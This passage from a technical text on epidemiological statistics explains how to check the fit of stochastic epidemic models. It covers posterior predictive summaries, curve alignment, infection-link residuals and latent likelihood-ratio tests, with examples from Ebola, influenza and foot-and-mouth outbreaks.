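### Matching the summary to the purpose

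A poorly chosen summary makes the check useless. In the district example, the total number of cases would always give a p-value of about 0.5, because the fitted mean reproduces the total. A better summary measures something fitting did not force the model to match.

In the 2015 journal version of their Ebola study, King and colleagues tested their fitted SEIR model by comparing the correlation between consecutive weekly counts in the real data and in simulations. The simulations followed the overall trend but fluctuated more from week to week than the real data. In Guinea and Liberia, the real correlation was higher than in nearly all of the 500 simulations. The model passed this check for Sierra Leone, but its fit there looked less convincing under stricter checks.

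This is probably because Ebola moved between local hotspots, whereas in the SEIR model, everyone in a country mixes evenly. Hotspots make movement restrictions and local coordination more promising than the model implies. A plot of the overall trend would not have revealed the problem.

Gibson and colleagues recommend choosing summaries that suit the model's purpose. The epidemic curve is a natural choice if officials want to forecast incidence. If they want to know how far infection travels, the modeller should also check whether infected places cluster as they do in the simulations. *Bayesian Analysis for Inference of an Emerging Epidemic* checks both for citrus canker, a disease of citrus trees.

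The two summaries together may not be enough for decisions about individual farms. Suppose disease infects 50 of 1,000 farms, and a model matches the epidemic curve perfectly but predicts infection on 50 other farms. It still gives 90% of farms the right status, because most farms stay healthy. The useful measure is the share of infected farms it identifies, which is zero.

Chance limits how well any model can predict which farms will be infected. Studies of Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic therefore used simulations to judge how much accuracy to expect. Researchers started the model from the farms' status on an early date and calculated how often it predicted their later status correctly. They then repeated the calculation with an epidemic simulated by the same model in place of the real one. If the model predicts its own epidemics no better than the real one, the remaining errors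 may be due to chance.

### Aligning the simulated epidemics

Chance also affects when an outbreak takes off. One infectious person may infect several others on the first day or nobody for two weeks, but the two epidemics then follow similar curves. *Posterior Predictive Checking for Partially Observed Stochastic Epidemic Models* (Aristotelous, Kypraios and O'Neill, 2022) shows that these random delays can hide a bad fit.

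An SIR model was fitted to about 170 removals generated at a constant average rate, with no epidemic. The model assumes that removals speed up and then slow down, so it was plainly wrong for these data. But the simulated curves of cumulative removals started at such different times that they covered a wide band, and the straight line of the data did not look unusual within it.

Their remedy is to slide each simulated curve along the time axis until it is as close as possible to the real one. The distance between two curves z and z* is

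d(z, z*) = √∫(z(t) − z*(t))² dt.

After this alignment the band became much narrower, and the real curve lay at its edge or outside it. Alignment can also show that a correct model fits. In another simulation, the fitted model itself generated the data, but the epidemic took off at an unusual time, so the fit looked doubtful until the curves were aligned.

Aristotelous and colleagues then measure the fit in two ways. The folded p-value is the share of simulated curves that lie closer to the average simulated curve than the real one does, so values near 1 suggest a bad fit. The other method records where the real curve lies among the simulated ones at each moment, much as a PIT value does for a single forecast. Here is an example with data from an ordinary SIR epidemic among 500 susceptible people:

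| Fitted model | Folded p-value | Time in the top or bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SIR (correct) | 0.23 | 7% |
| Infectious periods too similar | 0.95 | 71% |
| Infections rise with the square root of infectious people | 0.93 | 76% |

Results were less clear over repeated tests. For outbreaks among 500 susceptible people, the model with less variable infectious periods had a median folded p-value of 0.65 when it was wrong and 0.11 when it was right. In populations of 100 or 200, the values were usually too low to raise serious concern about a wrong infectious period. The tests were better at detecting both kinds of error in larger populations.

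The value of 0.11 shows how conservative the method is. With an exact test, a correct model would have a median of 0.5 and exceed 0.95 in one data set out of 20. Alignment probably makes the method more conservative, because it uses the real curve again to adjust the simulations. A modeller who rejected a model only above 0.95 would have missed nearly all the wrong infectious periods in populations of 500. Applying the whole procedure to data simulated from the fitted model would give a fairer threshold, but this takes much more computing.

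The method keeps only simulated outbreaks with the same final size as the real one. In the largest populations, models with the wrong infection rate produced 500 such outbreaks within the 15-hour limit for only 9 of 48 data sets. Failing to reach 500 is evidence against the model, and a modeller should report it instead of just running the computer for longer.

Aristotelous and colleagues also fitted the ordinary SIR model to two school outbreaks of H1N1 influenza:

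| | England | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 102 of 1,307 students | 105 of 1,314 students |
| School closed | Day 27 of 33 | Day 10 of 17 |
| Folded p-value | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Time in the top or bottom tenth | 12% | 76% |

The model ignores school closures, which may explain why it fitted the Chinese outbreak so much worse. In England, the school closed when the outbreak was nearly over, so leaving out the closure mattered less.

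Aligning the epidemic curves removes information about when an epidemic starts. This is reasonable for testing a model's infectious period, but a hospital that needs to know when admissions will rise should also compare the unaligned curves.

### Tests on infections that nobody observed

Some assumptions are easier to test on the infections than on the reports. Data augmentation fills in the unobserved infections during fitting, producing thousands of possible infection histories. The modeller can apply an ordinary statistical test to each history and record how often the model fails.

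One such test treats each individual as having an infection threshold, the total exposure they can withstand before becoming infected. Someone exposed at a rate of 0.2 per day who becomes infected after four days has a threshold of 0.8. In a standard epidemic model, the thresholds follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the transmission rate. Gibson and colleagues describe applying the test to a fungus spreading among radish plants. The filled-in thresholds did not follow this distribution well, which the researchers attributed to differences between repeated experiments.

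Infection-link residuals test a model's spatial kernel, which describes how transmission declines with distance. In *New model diagnostics for spatio-temporal systems in epidemiology and ecology*, Lau, Marion and colleagues (2014) list every pair of infectious and susceptible sites at the moment of each infection and sort the pairs by infection rate, from lowest to highest. Suppose a distant pair accounts for 10% of the total rate, a closer pair for 30% and a neighbouring pair for 60%. The residual is a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the distant pair was responsible for the infection, between 0.1 and 0.4 if the closer pair was, and between 0.4 and 1 if the neighbouring pair was.

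With the correct kernel, the residuals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model makes long-distance infections too rare, too many residuals fall near 0. Sorting is essential because in random order the residuals for distant infections would be scattered across the whole range, and the error would be hard to see.

Lau and colleagues compared this test with posterior predictive checks on a simulated epidemic in which infection could travel far. They fitted a model that wrongly restricted infection to short distances. Two standard measures of spatial clustering, Moran's I and Geary's c, showed nothing unusual at any of three dates. The residuals failed the test at the 5% level in 90% of the filled-in histories, and the test found no evidence against the correct model.

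Gibson and colleagues then studied the spread of giant hogweed across Great Britain, using surveys from 1970, 1987 and 2000. The 1987 survey was incomplete, so the model also estimated how often surveyors had missed an occupied site. They report that the residuals gave significant evidence against models that allowed long-range spread and ignored how suitable each site was for the plant. *Data-Driven Risk Assessment from Small Scale Epidemics* uses residuals of this kind alongside DIC to choose among four spatial kernels for classical swine fever.

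Results for foot-and-mouth disease depend on which assumption the researchers tested. One analysis of the 2001 epidemic compared farms' imputed infectious periods with the assumed distribution and found no evidence against it. A later study of a local British outbreak, *Model diagnostics and refinement for phylodynamic models* (2019), found strong evidence against the assumption that each infected host carries only one genetic variant of the virus. A model that allowed several variants per host appeared to fit better.

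### Latent likelihood-ratio tests

If the modeller suspects a particular error, a likelihood ratio can test for it more directly. Thong, Streftaris and Gibson (2020), in *Latent likelihood ratio tests for assessing spatial kernels in epidemic models*, start with a fitted model and a specific alternative. For each filled-in history x, with its parameters θ, they calculate

T = π₀(x | θ) / π₁(x | θ̂₁),

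where π₀ and π₁ are the likelihoods under the fitted model and the alternative, and θ̂₁ is the alternative's best estimate from x. A low ratio favours the alternative. They then simulate a new history from the fitted model and calculate its ratio in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated histories with a lower ratio than the filled-in ones. Only the fitted model needs a full Bayesian analysis, and the alternative needs no prior.

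Thong and colleagues compared this test with infection-link residuals in a simulated population of 1,000 hosts. The true spatial kernel was exponential, and they fitted a power-law kernel, which allows much more long-distance infection, and a Gaussian kernel, which allows less. The table shows the average p-values for their basic epidemic, with the exponential kernel as the alternative.

| Fitted kernel | Hosts infected when observation ended | Infection-link residuals | Likelihood ratio |
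|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 40% | <0.001 | 0.05 |
| Power law | 100% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Gaussian | 40% | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian | 100% | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| Exponential (correct) | 40% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Exponential (correct) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The residuals quickly revealed the power-law error but not the subtler Gaussian one, even with data from the whole epidemic. The likelihood ratio detected both, although the evidence was weaker early on. However, it had a considerable advantage because the alternative was the true kernel, and in a real epidemic nobody knows which alternative to specify. Thong and colleagues also checked for false alarms on only one simulated data set, so the false-alarm rate remains uncertain.

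### Filled-in data tend to agree with the model

All these tests on hidden infections share a weakness, because the fitted model helps create the histories that the modeller then tests. If the data determine 20 infectious periods and the model supplies another 80, those 80 will follow the assumed distribution even if the real ones did not. If the reports contain no information about the hidden quantity, the test can't detect any error in the model's assumptions about it.

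The reassuring result for infectious periods in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because the model failed even though it was used to help fill in the data.

Thong and colleagues tried to reduce this reinforcement with a version of the likelihood ratio that uses less of the filled-in history. It ignores exact infection times and considers only which susceptible host was infected. For the power-law kernel, this version worked well when the epidemic was complete, but when only 40% of hosts had been infected, its average p-value was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for the full version. Leaving out filled-in data also discards real information, so the reduced version isn't always better.

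Tests on hidden infections also cannot distinguish between models that give the same probability to every possible set of reports, because filling in the infections under each model adds no evidence about which model is right.

### Deciding which errors to look for

No epidemic model is exactly right, so a large enough data set will reveal a fault in any of them. The statistician George Box advised scientists in 1976 to "worry selectively" about such faults. Gibson and colleagues apply this advice to epidemics by asking which errors would change the decision.

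If officials plan to cull animals within a certain radius of each infected farm, the spatial kernel matters a great deal, while the exact distribution of a short latent period probably matters little. For a quarantine policy, the distribution of the infectious period matters more, because a few people who stay infectious for a long time could keep transmission going after most have recovered.

With this approach, modellers may test only for errors they have already imagined and overlook others, such as the missing latent period in all the Hagelloch measles models. Running dozens of checks doesn't fully solve the problem, because a correct model has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent, exact tests at the 5% level.

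A sensible compromise is to choose a few targeted tests in advance and add some general checks that don't depend on suspecting a particular flaw. A likelihood benchmark is a useful general check, especially when the modeller examines which weeks or places account for a poor score. King and colleagues' week-to-week correlation is another general check.

In Haiti, the decision depended on whether cholera would disappear without a large vaccination campaign. A close match to the epidemic's large early peak was weak evidence about that. The original deterministic fit gave most weight to weeks with many cases, and all the teams started their forecasts from the beginning of the epidemic instead of from its latest state. It would have been more relevant to check whether the models reproduced the long periods with few or no reported cases in the final years.
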